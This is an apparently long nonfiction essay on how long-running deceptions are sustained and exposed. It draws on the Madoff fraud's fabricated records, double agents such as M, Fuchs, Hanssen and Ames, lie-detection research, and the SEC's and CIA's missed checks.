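The firm ran its two businesses on separate IBM servers. The server for genuine trading, which employees called House 05, received data from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing house that holds securities for financial firms and records who owns them. Employees regularly compared the DTC's figures with their own and printed a list of any differences. House 17, the server for the advisory business, held only what employees had entered and did not compare it with any outside records.

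The records on House 17 therefore only had to be consistent with one another, which is fairly easy when one set of programs produces them all. According to Bharara and colleagues, Bonventre joked that no advisory trade would ever appear on a report of mismatches, because none of the trades had existed.

For about twenty years some of these records were crude. A genuine trade blotter, or daily list of trades, names the counterparty, the firm on the other side of each trade. The House 17 programs, which dated from the late 1970s, entered "clearing bank" every time, and nobody could have explained who that was. This didn't endanger the fraud while outsiders saw only statements and confirmation slips. But DiPascali testified that around 2000 Madoff became anxious about what he could show to anyone who asked for the blotters.

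O'Hara and Perez helped DiPascali build better fake records. DiPascali said of one, a blotter from January 2006, "We didn't have it. We built it." It covers a client that had supposedly bought 3,668 options. A program split this order into unequal pieces, assigned each piece to a dealer picked at random from a list Madoff had supplied, and added made-up account numbers. The pieces still had to add up to 3,668, because the client already had a slip with that number on it.

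Other programs split each stock trade into as many as 15 pieces and gave every piece a random time and transaction number. If twenty clients each bought forty stocks and the average trade had eight pieces, one entry into the market would take 6,400 lines. A person making up that many lines would probably get tired and repeat himself, and the 2010 indictment lists avoiding suspicious patterns as one of Madoff's goals. Random numbers solve that problem, but unless somebody saves the output, a second printing may show different dealers for the same trade.

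### A different past for each audience

Around 2003, outsiders began asking to see Madoff's records. They included the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, and a European accounting firm acting for a bank whose client had invested with him. Madoff's staff made special records for each.

| | Shown to the SEC | Shown to the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory clients | About twenty | About twenty |
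| Counterparties | European | American |
| Who held the clients' securities | Other financial institutions | Madoff's firm, through the DTC |
| Main support for this | Statements with no holdings on them | Counterfeit DTC reports |

The counterparties were always on the other side of the Atlantic from whoever was asking, on the theory that foreign institutions are harder to check with. For the SEC to believe that the dealers were European, the trades had to appear to take place during London hours, so a program changed the recorded times to before the American markets opened.

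Madoff also wanted the SEC to think his firm did not hold its clients' securities. Otherwise the SEC could have asked the DTC about them and learned that they did not exist. The special records might list the client "ABC Fund" as "XYZ Financial Institution", acting for the benefit of ABC Fund. Madoff could not use this story with the accounting firm, because he had already told it that his firm did hold the securities.

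The accounting firm therefore needed to see DTC reports. In January 2004 O'Hara wrote a program that took the genuine DTC data for a given month from a backup tape and added the imaginary holdings, which meant that much of each counterfeit report was true. Madoff and his staff also worked on how the reports looked. In the late 1990s, Madoff held an earlier version up to a window beside a genuine report to compare them. Years later, Crupi and the programmers tossed another report around the office so that it would look used.

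Tax auditors got yet another version of the records. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Former Director Of Operations For Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, Daniel Bonventre* that Madoff under-reported his income by tens of millions of dollars a year, and that Bonventre created false, backdated records to match the returns. For a 2007 audit, O'Hara and a colleague added imaginary trades in Apple stock to make the figures fit.

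At the trial, prosecutor John Zach told the judge that the staff had first produced the records for the SEC, then completely redone them to fit a different scenario, and changed them back when the SEC returned. The lawyers had trouble naming these documents. Zach called some of them "a fake version of the fake records", and the judge predicted that the court would have a glossary by the end of the day.

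The programs could quickly change the firm's records, but not the copies that auditors had taken away. Somebody at the firm therefore had to know which version each audience had seen, though nobody had to remember individual trades. DiPascali said there had been too many versions of the blotters to count. The firm relied on files for this too. The programmers made one list of altered client names for the SEC's 2004 review and others for later reviews, and the special programs used whichever list applied.

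### Which documents had to agree

A single invented trade could appear in half a dozen places. The main connections were these:

| Document | What it had to agree with |
|---|---|
| Client's statement | Confirmation slips, earlier statements, published prices, dividends, stock splits, tax forms |
| Trade blotter | Quantities and prices on the slips, the counterparties' trading hours |
| Order report, listing when each order arrived | Times and quantities on the blotter |
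| Stock record, listing all holdings | Clients' statements, DTC reports |
| General ledger | Financial reports to the SEC, Madoff's tax returns |

Changing one document therefore meant changing others. In March 2007 Bongiorno asked O'Hara to cancel three sales from late 2006 in an account belonging to Madoff's nephew. The total on the nephew's tax form then had to fall from $4,370,350 to $683,250. She also asked for a correction to his dividends.

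A bigger revision came in 2002, when a pension plan faced a government audit. Its July statement showed 91 percent of the money in stocks, which Madoff thought would look too risky. According to the 2013 indictment, Bongiorno reissued seven months of statements, and the new one for July had everything in Treasury securities. She did this rather than invent a sale of the stocks and a purchase of something safer. It was safe only if nobody compared the new statements with the old ones.

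Backdating by many years was harder because the firm's documents used to look different. In November 2002 Bongiorno added two fake trades to Bonventre's account: a purchase of about $90,000 of stock, dated January 1990, and a sale for nearly $1.1 million. The firm had kept its old stationery for this purpose. The purchase slip correctly showed a telex number and lacked the letters "LLC", which the firm added to its name only in the early 2000s. But the account number on the slip contained both letters and digits, and DiPascali testified that, as far as he knew, account numbers in 1990 had only digits.

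Bongiorno may have forgotten the old numbering or not thought of it. A record contains only the details that someone thought to keep, and the firm's collection of stationery did not show what staff had typed on it.

### One employee, several people

Shared records also let several people pose as one person. North Korea has placed many of its programmers in remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. The programmer does the work from abroad, while a helper in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running so that the programmer seems to be logging in from an American home.

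Christina Chapman ran such an operation from her house in Arizona, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the workers she helped used 68 stolen identities and got jobs at 309 American companies. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She had labeled each one with a note giving the company and identity that went with it.

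Chapman could hardly have managed without the notes, because she and the workers had to agree on which name went with which employer. An employee who asked for help with one company's laptop and gave the name he used at another would expose both jobs. They did not need to share a memory of each invented employee's life. The notes also gave investigators a list of identities and companies.

### Records as evidence

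A record of a lie is useful to a deceiver because it is accurate, and useful to an investigator for the same reason. Bonventre once wrote to Bongiorno, "I need a long term capital gain of $449000", and gave her the other figures. The note ensured that she got the numbers roughly right, but it also made it hard for him to claim at trial that he had believed his trades were real.

The firm's files contained many such papers. On a calendar page for December 27, 1999, Crupi had written down a purchase of Treasury bills dated December 13, and a client's statement listed the purchase under December 13. Someone had also kept the pension plan's original statements, crossed out and with a sticky note reading "Old statements". Employees probably kept papers like these to tell which version was current. Prosecutors used them to show the jury that there had been more than one version.

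O'Hara and Perez seem to have understood the danger. In April 2006 they deleted hundreds of the special programs. That September they told Madoff that they would stop writing them, but they accepted raises of about 20 percent and kept working. They refused to enter data themselves because, DiPascali testified, they "didn't want their fingerprints on this crap any longer". O'Hara suggested that Madoff pay him in diamonds, which would leave no paper trail.

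The new programs they wrote left fewer traces. An employee could use them to edit a copy of certain clients' files and print reports from it, after which the program deleted the edited files. Deleting the files protected the firm if anyone later searched the computer, but it also removed the easiest way to check what an auditor had seen. Someone would have had to keep the printouts, which could also be evidence. The deletions didn't protect the programmers, because an analyst could still list hundreds of House 17 programs that they had created or changed in 2007 and 2008 alone, and some of the code had no plausible honest use.

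Spies can avoid this problem by carrying information in their heads, but few do. Of the media that Herbig found reported for passing information, memory made up 5 percent in cases that began before 1980, 13 percent in those from the 1980s and 14 percent in those since 1990. The rest involved something a guard might find, such as a document or a disk. These figures concern stolen secrets, which a spy has to remember only until he hands them over, whereas a trader would have to remember a false trading history for years.

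Even Ana Montes, who memorized classified reports, left a record. The FBI recovered some of the text she had typed up on her laptop and deleted.

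## Compartmentalization in organizations and in the mind

Written records are dangerous to a deceiver partly because a single file can reveal the whole deception. A deceiver can limit this danger by dividing up the knowledge so that nobody who sees one part can work out the rest. Intelligence services and companies call this compartmentalization. The word also describes how one person can supposedly hold two sets of loyalties without either interfering with the other. Files and witnesses can show which employee knew what, but the evidence for mental compartments is mostly what people said about themselves after their arrest.

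If n people each know both what really happened and what outsiders are supposed to believe, any of them might mix up the two versions or confess. If each person has a 1 percent chance per year of giving the secret away, independently of the others, the chance that the secret lasts twenty years is 0.99^(20n). That is 82 percent for one person, 37 percent for five and 6 percent for fourteen.

Dividing knowledge lowers the risk of a leak, because someone who knows only the false version can't reveal the true one. But it also raises the risk of an accidental discovery, because that person doesn't know what to avoid. Kathe Swanson exposed the fraud in Dixon by asking the bank for every account, unaware that one of them was secret.

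### Who knew what at Madoff's firm

The 2013 indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York names thirteen people who helped Bernard Madoff with "different aspects" of his fraud, so his firm had about fourteen insiders, including him. For a group of that size to have even odds of keeping a secret for twenty years, each member's risk of giving it away would have to be about one in 400 a year, and Madoff's fraud lasted longer than twenty years. The insiders had good reasons to keep quiet, since Bonventre alone received more than $15 million, but it probably helped that many of them dealt with only part of the scheme.

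The advisory business had its own staff, computer and work area on the 17th floor of a Manhattan tower. Most of the firm's traders sat two floors above, dealt in real shares and never faced charges. A trader could therefore spend years at the firm without seeing a false client statement.

Staff on the fraudulent side divided the work further. In November 1992, for example, some of them invented trades while another disguised how borrowed money was used. The SEC had just shut down Avellino & Bienes, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff, and a court-appointed receiver wanted the fund's records and more than $300 million. The bank account behind the Ponzi scheme held about $9 million. According to the indictment, Bongiorno, Crupi and DiPascali helped Madoff invent at least three years of profitable trading for the fund. Madoff got cash and securities from his oldest clients and borrowed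 against the securities. Bonventre then made false entries in the ledger so that the firm seemed to have spent the loans on assets for itself.

But Madoff could not keep the real and fake businesses entirely separate, because the real one was losing money. From about 1998 he supported it with nearly $800 million from the advisory clients' account. Enrica Cotellessa-Pitz, the firm's controller, testified that the staff first recorded these transfers as interest, later as commission on individual stocks, and finally as general commission income. The false entries kept the traders from learning where the money came from, but making them required bookkeepers who could see the records of both businesses.

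How much each employee understood is still in dispute. An employee might know that a particular record was false without knowing that the firm almost never traded for its clients, or that one client's deposit paid for another's withdrawal. After the jury convicted all five defendants, four maintained their innocence, while Bongiorno mainly disputed the size of her role. Bonventre's lawyers said there was no evidence he knew the clients' money was not being invested.

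Bharara and colleagues, the prosecutors, replied that Bonventre had asked for fake trades in his own account and had gone over with DiPascali what he would say if the fraud collapsed. They also pointed out that Bongiorno and Crupi had each kept track of the clients' bank account, which employees called "Annette's checkbook" or "Jodi's checkbook". None of the transfers into or out of the account matched a purchase or sale of securities, so those two, at least, seem unlikely to have been ignorant of the fraud. But prosecutors write a brief to make the strongest case against the defendants, and DiPascali had at first lied to the programmers about the purpose of some of their work.

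Compartmentalization also makes it easier to recruit an employee into a fraud and easier for him to stay in it. If he handles only one part, he can say afterwards that he never understood the rest, and he may half believe that while the fraud is going on.

### M and his three services

*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Braat and de Jong, 2022) describes a Dutch double agent, called M, who pretended to spy for East Germany for 22 years. When the Stasi recruited him in 1968, he was already in touch with Dutch intelligence, which told him to accept. In 1981 the Dutch security service, the BVD, handed him over to the CIA. Double agents usually last two or three years, because the enemy starts asking for better secrets or the strain becomes too great.

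Much of what M told the East Germans was true. He did work for a large multinational company and travel for it. He said he was willing to spy because of social and racial injustice he had seen in the West, according to The World's *Revealed* (2022), a popular account by the same researchers. Like Victor Manuel Rocha, the ambassador who spied for Cuba, he mainly had to fake his loyalties.

In 1985 the East Germans asked M to let the CIA recruit him, so that he could spy on the Americans for them. The CIA, which already employed him, decided to play along. M was now a CIA agent pretending to be an East German agent who was pretending to be a CIA agent. Although his position was more complicated, his life may have become simpler, because he presumably no longer had to hide all his meetings with Americans from the East Germans, only which side he was really on.

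The same year, East German officers woke M at four in the morning, took him to a prison in his pajamas and interrogated him naked, calling him a traitor. He told himself to keep denying everything. He noticed that the accusations were vague, which suggested that his interrogators had no proof. That afternoon his two handlers congratulated him on passing the test, and the head of East German foreign intelligence gave him a medal.

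M could control what he said, but not what other people did with his secret. He dealt with five or six BVD men and a succession of CIA handlers, who changed jobs about every four years, so the number of people who knew both versions kept growing. When he described his East German handler, Wolfgang Koch, to the CIA, he had often mentioned Koch's brown eyes. At a meeting in Zagreb in 1988, Koch suddenly said to him in English, "You don't like brown eyes, do you?" M concluded that someone inside the CIA had betrayed him, and he was afraid to report the remark even to the Americans. He suspects Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Moscow at the time, but nobody has confirmed that Ames betrayed him. The East Germans grew colder but did not cancel their last meeting with him until February 1990.

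Most of this story comes from four long interviews with M in 2019. Letters from the German and Dutch authorities confirm that he worked for both the Stasi and the BVD, but the Dutch service refused to show the researchers its file. M's memory is also imperfect. He complained that the BVD had never given him so much as a ballpoint pen, but later remembered an occasional bottle of wine. When he finally read part of his Dutch file, he found a paper he had signed in 1981 releasing the BVD from any further responsibility for him, which he had completely forgotten. He was apparently able to deceive the Stasi for two decades even though he could forget important documents.

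### Fuchs and Hanssen

M was one of the people who knew both versions, and he somehow kept them apart in his mind. The best-known description of how that might feel comes from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and at Los Alamos. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union from the early 1940s until 1949 and confessed to William Skardon of MI5 early in 1950.

Klaus Fuchs said, "I used my Marxist philosophy to establish in my mind two separate compartments" (History Revealed, *Klaus Fuchs*). In one, he allowed himself to have friends and help people. In the version of his statement printed by Stars and Stripes (1950), he said he could be relaxed with them because he knew "the other compartment would step in" if he came close to danger. Looking back, he thought the best name for this was "controlled schizophrenia", using the word in its popular sense of a split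 mind rather than for the psychiatric illness. Time reported that the prosecutor compared him to Jekyll and Hyde.

Fuchs probably relied on mental compartments less than this suggests. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked with him, said that Fuchs stayed out of political discussions and hardly needed to ask colleagues for information, because he knew as much as anyone. He therefore told few lies in social settings. He also benefited from organizational compartmentalization. In the extract published as The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he knew some of his Soviet intermediaries only by sight.

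The two compartments did not stay separate. In the same extract, Fuchs describes worrying, once he was at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, about what he was handing over. He began to hold some of it back, in a process that "went up and down with my inner struggles". He had come to admire the decency of the English people he met there. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says that he first denied spying and a month later told Skardon that his conscience had compelled him to confess. If his conscience was the reason, the friendly compartment had been affecting the other one for some time.

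Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, looks like a more extreme case. His colleagues saw a dour anti-Communist who had six children and went to Mass every day. The Russians knew him as "Ramon Garcia", a volunteer who communicated by letter and hidden packages and refused to say who he was. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he spied in three separate periods between November 1979 and February 2001, for a total of about nine years out of 21. Because he withheld his name, his handlers could not connect the two identities, and a Russian defector could not simply identify him.

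Robert Hanssen hid his name from the Russians he spied for, but he was careless about protecting his identity. He passed them documents that could only have come from the FBI and suggested that they recruit his best friend. He put much of their cash in a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia. The Russians thought it was a trap and complained to the American government. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen, who followed the inquiry on the bureau's computers.

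Hanssen's religion also affected his spying, if his account is true. He said that after his wife caught him with a Russian message in 1981, he confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity. Hanssen said he then stopped spying and made several $1,000 donations. He also said he stopped in 1991 because of guilt and confession. The Inspector General doubted that explanation, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that a new hunt for spies had begun.

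Specialists on long-term deception say more about why people start than about how they keep two lives apart. The psychiatrist David Charney worked for the defense of three captured spies, including Hanssen. He writes in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010) that he could see each of them for up to two hours a week for a year. He concluded that all three had begun from "an intolerable sense of personal failure" (quoted by Fox News' *The Foxhole*). The spy feels better at first. Then the excitement wears off and leaves him with an exhausting second job, according to the summary of Charney's view in NOIR4USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*.

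In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), which includes an article she first wrote for the CIA in 2003, Wilder says that anyone who passes secrets to an enemy takes on a second identity and must then keep it separate from the public one, which some people enjoy and others find draining. She also says that psychologists consistently find psychopathic, narcissistic, immature and grandiose traits in spies. An evaluation of Hanssen found psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent features.

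This offers a more ordinary explanation of his calm. Someone who feels little guilt about betraying his colleagues doesn't need to compartmentalize it. But neither Charney nor Wilder could examine spies who were never caught, and a captured spy talking to his own side's psychiatrist has an interest in seeming troubled rather than greedy.

### Is there a mechanism?

Mental compartments would explain something only if they did what an ordinary mind doesn't, such as making knowledge in one hard to reach from the other, or keeping doubts in one from affecting the other. Fuchs's doubts did spread, and for the second compartment to "step in" at a dangerous moment, some part of him had to be following the friendly conversation with full knowledge of what he was hiding.

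Laboratory evidence also counts against the idea that the mind has sealed compartments. In the experiments on lying, the true answer seems to come to mind even when people intend to give a false one. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients with dissociative identity disorder, who reported that one of their identities could not remember what another had learned. The tests showed that the knowledge had carried over anyway. If these patients have no sealed compartments, Fuchs probably had none either.

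So "compartmentalization" looks more like a name for leading two lives without constant confusion or distress than an explanation of how a person does it. At least three other ideas might explain that.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may give himself away by seeming nervous or thinking too hard, and he avoids both if he believes what he is saying. He doesn't need to hold two contradictory beliefs, because he can avoid looking for unwelcome information. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this in a 2019 experiment. Some participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. These participants became more confident that they had done well, and greater confidence made people more persuasive.

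But forgetting that one is a spy would take much more self-deception than overrating a test score. Hanssen had to know he was a spy to collect his packages and search the FBI's files for his own name. He could deceive himself only about what the spying meant. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who gave secrets to Israel, wrote from prison that he had not spied "against" the United States. He may have believed this for years, but he was also campaigning for his release, and nobody can tell from the letter whether he meant it.

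Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is that people can do things they would normally condemn by switching off their own disapproval. They may say that the act serves a higher cause or that others do worse, play down the harm, or blame the victim. The theory does not require them to hold any false belief about the facts. In an experiment Bandura published with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975, participants thought they were giving electric shocks to a group for poor decisions. They chose stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe the group as animalistic.

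Spies talk about themselves much as Bandura's theory predicts. M said he had not thought of himself as deceiving anyone, because he was "a soldier in the cold war". Frank Terpil, a former CIA officer who sold weapons and secrets, compared himself to people who worked for the makers of napalm. Ames said he did not believe he had affected the security of the United States, and Hanssen said that "a little espionage doesn't amount to a hill of beans". Wilder collected the last three remarks. At least Terpil's and Ames's come from interviews they gave after the authorities had caught up with them, so these excuses may not be what kept them comfortable at the time. The theory also explains why a spy can live with himself, but not why he doesn't let something slip in everyday conversation.

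The simplest explanation for Fuchs's compartmentalization is that different situations bring different things to mind. At a dinner party in Harwell, nothing on the table would remind him of plutonium. When he met his Soviet contact, little would remind him of his friends. Most people, without having two minds, do something similar when they swear in front of colleagues but not in front of their grandmother.

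There is decent evidence that settings have a modest effect on memory. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Steven Smith and Edward Vela found that people remembered things better in the place where they had learned them. It is less clear that settings affect honesty. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal had 128 bank employees toss coins in private and report the results, and paid them for each winning toss they reported. Employees who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58 percent of the time, and the others 52 percent. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with bankers in other countries and found no such difference.

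Cueing can't be the whole answer either, because people's minds often wander to their secrets when nothing in the conversation calls for it. But it requires no special talent, and it fits how deceptions seem to fail. The undercover policeman whose girlfriend showed his photograph to a fellow activist had kept his identities straight, but somebody from one setting had turned up in the other. From this evidence, I think cueing does the most to keep the two stories apart from hour to hour, and moral disengagement does much to keep the deceiver willing to go on, though nobody has tested either explanation on people who led double lives for years.

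### What a double life costs

A deceiver who keeps his stories apart may still find it hard to live with them. M's debriefings in Eastern Europe lasted three to ten days, and his wife said he came home completely exhausted from watching every word and gesture. In the early 1990s he had a breakdown and needed psychiatric treatment. In 2016 he spent a night in a hospital emergency ward. He asked the Dutch service to help him find a therapist with experience of double agents, but its legal department advised him to see his family doctor.

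Loneliness seems to have troubled M more than the effort of lying. "You do not have any colleagues in espionage," he told the researchers. Hanssen also complained to the Russians of "a long and lonely time" and wrote, "I hate silence." But M described the end of his double life as a shock, because he had been in the middle of world events and was suddenly sitting at home. Some of his distress may have come from losing the work.

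It is less clear that double lives drive people to drink. Ames drank heavily, but he had done so for years before he sold any secrets. Edward Lee Howard, who lost his CIA job in 1983, was drinking more and more before he turned to the KGB. Hanssen had no alcohol problem. In Charney's theory, as NOIR4USA explains it, drinking and spying are alternative ways of escaping a sense of failure, so similar people would be prone to both even if neither caused the other. A fair test would compare spies with loyal colleagues from the same offices, some of whom also drank a lot.

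Many of these people also wanted somebody to know what they had done. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, asked to become a colonel in both countries' armies. His handlers arranged it in a London hotel and photographed him in each uniform. Braat and de Jong argue that an agent depends on his handlers for recognition because he can't get it anywhere else. The East Germans understood this. They took M to toy shops to buy model trains and gave him a crystal vase when he married. The BVD's managers considered giving him a wedding present but decided against it because he had already claimed too much in expenses. M grew fonder of the East Germans he was deceiving than of the Dutch officers he worked for.

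An agent can also confide in his wife, though then one more person knows both the truth and the cover story. M told his fiancée that he was working against the Stasi but kept the details from her. Joe Cassidy, who worked for the FBI against Soviet military intelligence for about twenty years, told his wife but not his children. Morris Childs made 52 trips behind the Iron Curtain for the FBI, and his wife went with him on most of them. A wife who knows may make a long deception easier to bear, but many short-lived double agents may also have had wives who knew, without anyone having written about them.

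Garbo's wife knew from the beginning too. In 1943, homesick in London, she threatened to go to the Spanish embassy and reveal everything. MI5 pretended to arrest her husband, and she promised not to interfere again.

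## How seldom the story is tested, and what ends it

A wife who knows the truth can end a deception whenever she likes, but everyone else has to find a reason to doubt the story and then check it, and people seldom do either. How consistent a deceiver needs to be therefore depends largely on how often someone checks.

The earlier calculation about daily slips also works for checks. If each checked statement has an independent chance e of exposing a contradiction, the chance of surviving n checks is

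(1 − e)^n.

If e is 1 percent, the deceiver has an 82 percent chance of surviving 20 checks, but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. A more careless deceiver, with an e of 10 percent, has an 81 percent chance of surviving two checks. A careless deceiver can therefore outlast a careful one who is checked far more often.

Real checks are not independent, though. If ten colleagues ask a man where he went to school, they all get the same rehearsed answer, and if it satisfies the first it will probably satisfy the rest. But someone who finds one contradiction usually looks for more. Deceivers also differ in how often they contradict themselves. If half never do and the other half do so in 2 percent of checks, the average is still 1 percent, but about half of all deceivers would survive 500 checks.

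The number e also combines three steps, since a contradiction has to come up and the checker has to notice it and act on it. If a check brings up a contradiction one time in four, and the checker notices half of these and pursues a tenth of those he notices, e is only 1.25 percent. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people notice contradictions. In the cases of Bernard Madoff and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, people noticed them several times but didn't pursue them.

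### Why people believe what they hear

The communication researcher Timothy Levine came up with the idea of a truth-default. He argues in *Truth Default Theory* that people usually don't even consider that what they hear might be false. Suspicion can come from an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. In one of his first experiments, published with Steven McCornack in 1990, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned toward believing.

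Levine at first attributed this trust to lazy thinking, but he now considers trust useful, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work if listeners doubted everything. In his theory, which draws on Gerd Gigerenzer's work on bounded rationality, listeners rely on a heuristic, as the deceiver does.

People are also poor at spotting lies when they try. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. Their average accuracy was just under 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies.

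These experiments typically use equal numbers of truths and lies, which is much more lying than most people encounter. Levine and Hee Sun Park showed that accuracy depends on the mix:

accuracy = (accuracy for truths × share of truths) + (accuracy for lies × share of lies).

By this calculation, a listener judges 54 percent of statements correctly when half are lies. If only one in 100 is a lie, the figure rises to about 61 percent, because believing an honest person counts as a correct judgment. But that listener would also doubt 39 percent of the true statements, and only about one in 80 of his suspicions would be correct. Ignoring such hunches is therefore quite sensible, though it helps the few people who are lying. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data, taking into account the artificial mix of true and false statements.

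Some researchers think the 54 percent figure understates people's ability. When they ask participants to rate honesty on a scale instead of choosing "truth" or "lie", honest statements consistently get higher average ratings than lies. But 54 percent is also reliably better than chance, and a reliable difference can still be too small to help someone much in deciding whether to believe a particular colleague.

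Others dispute the theory itself. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare Levine's theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account. In the rival account, people weigh each piece of information by how revealing it seems, and use the same kind of reasoning whether they conclude that a statement is true or false. An investor might trust Madoff after judging that famous financiers are rarely crooks, whereas in Levine's theory the investor may never have considered whether Madoff was honest. If the rival account is right, small doubts should gradually add up, making a twenty-year deception harder to sustain.

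Training people to watch for the right signs has limits too. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* reports that 72 percent of surveyed experts agreed that liars give fewer details than honest people, and in it Aldert Vrij recommends studying what people say instead of how they behave. But Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, found that people's beliefs about such verbal cues were associated with how well they recognized truths, not lies. Liars can also supply as much detail as a listener wants by borrowing it from real experience.

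A more important reservation for long deceptions is that most participants in these studies judge a stranger from a short statement, with nothing to check it against. A colleague of ten years can compare what a man says with the car he drives and with information from his bank and his brother. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes Levine's advice to look for such evidence, consider motives and get people to confess. In a 2002 study, Park, Levine and others asked students how they had discovered a lie in real life. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days or months after the lie.

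### The SEC's questions for Madoff

The SEC had more than sixteen years to look for such evidence against Madoff. Its inspector general, David Kotz, testified in *Senate Hearing 111-368* (U.S. Senate, 2009) that the agency received six substantial complaints between June 1992 and December 2008 and conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's advisory business. The SEC never verified his trades with an independent third party.

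In 1992 the SEC suspected a Madoff associate of running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff was repaying the associate's clients with other clients' money, but the SEC did not seriously consider this possibility, even though it learned that he made all the investment decisions. Courthouse News quotes Kotz's view that asking Madoff for records would probably have exposed him that year. This may be too optimistic, since Madoff's staff were inventing records at the time. Records from the clearing house would have been a much better test.

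The SEC's next serious opportunity to catch Madoff came in May 2003, when a hedge fund manager complained to the agency, questioning whether Madoff's trading was even possible. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the Washington office waited more than six months to start an examination. Its examiners focused on front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order, rather than on the manager's question, because front-running was their area of expertise.

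The New York office then opened its own examination after finding emails in which people at another investment firm worried about Madoff. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff told the New York examiners that he had already given the same information to Washington.

The New York examiners caught Madoff changing his story. He said he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, and then "closer to 15". He also said he no longer used options, although the emails and two magazine articles described them as part of his strategy. The examiners recorded some of these changes in a memo, and one examiner doubted that the account numbers were accurate. But they mostly took their questions back to Madoff and accepted his answers.

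They came close to asking someone else. The Washington team drafted a letter requesting trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw brokers, but never sent it because the team judged that the data would take too long to review. The New York office wrote to Barclays, through which Madoff claimed to clear trades in London. The bank replied that his account there was new and had no recent transactions. It also mentioned that he dealt with an affiliate, but nobody contacted the affiliate.

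The most detailed warning came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about thirty warning signs and called it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. SEC investigators discounted it partly because Markopolos was not an insider and had mentioned a reward. They focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser.

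In 2006, during this investigation, Madoff gave the SEC his account number at the DTC, the clearing house that could show which securities he really held. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told Kotz's office, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. He expected the SEC to call the DTC on Monday morning, but the SEC didn't call.

Consultants working for Kotz later made the comparison the examiners had skipped. They looked at fourteen stocks that one client fund had supposedly traded over four days in March 2005. In every stock, on every day they compared, the fund's supposed trades exceeded the total volume Madoff's firm had reported to the NASD.

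A single value of e is clearly wrong for this case. Madoff survived sixteen years of intermittent questioning, even when he answered badly, but one phone call to the DTC, answered honestly, would almost certainly have exposed him.

Truth-default theory explains part of the SEC's failure. Kotz said the staff trusted Madoff too much, and Madoff impressed junior examiners by dropping names and claiming to be on the short list for SEC chairman. According to CBS News, Madoff told Kotz that his reputation kept the SEC from ever considering a Ponzi scheme. But the examiners were suspicious enough to spend weeks looking for a different crime, so they were not simply believing him by default. Managers also wanted them to finish and start the next examination, and one team feared legal liability if it contacted his client funds. Even an examiner who disbelieved Madoff might have had trouble getting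 permission to make the call.

### The CIA's questions for Ames

Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) calls him the most damaging spy in the CIA's history. He betrayed over 100 operations and received about $2.5 million, and ten Soviet sources of the CIA and FBI were executed.

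Ames was not careful, and his memory was not especially good. In October 1990 he missed a meeting with his Soviet contact because he went to Zurich instead of Vienna, and a few months later he got the meeting place wrong again. He routinely left his safe open. In September 1993 he let his boss play games on a laptop that held a large collection of secret files, including one called "VLAD", the name of his Soviet case officer.

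Ames explained his money by saying that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family, but the details varied. He and Rosario told a title insurance agent that they had bought their $540,000 house with an inheritance. He apparently told close friends that her uncle had bought it to celebrate the birth of their son. He also had a notarized letter prepared that described it as a gift from her mother. Anyone who compared the three accounts would have found a contradiction, but different people had each one. Ames expected someone to ask how he had paid for the house, and said that nobody ever did.

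The CIA did test him twice with a polygraph, a machine that records bodily reactions such as sweating while a person answers questions. In May 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said he was worried that the Soviets would approach him in Rome, where he was about to be posted. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who looked at the charts in 1993 concluded that he had never resolved the problem, and they also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets.

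In April 1991 Ames reacted to a polygraph question about hidden contacts with foreigners. After several hours, the examiner stopped and asked him to come back. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". But he had not seen the results of a new background investigation, in which coworkers described Ames's spending, because the CIA completed it on the day of his test.

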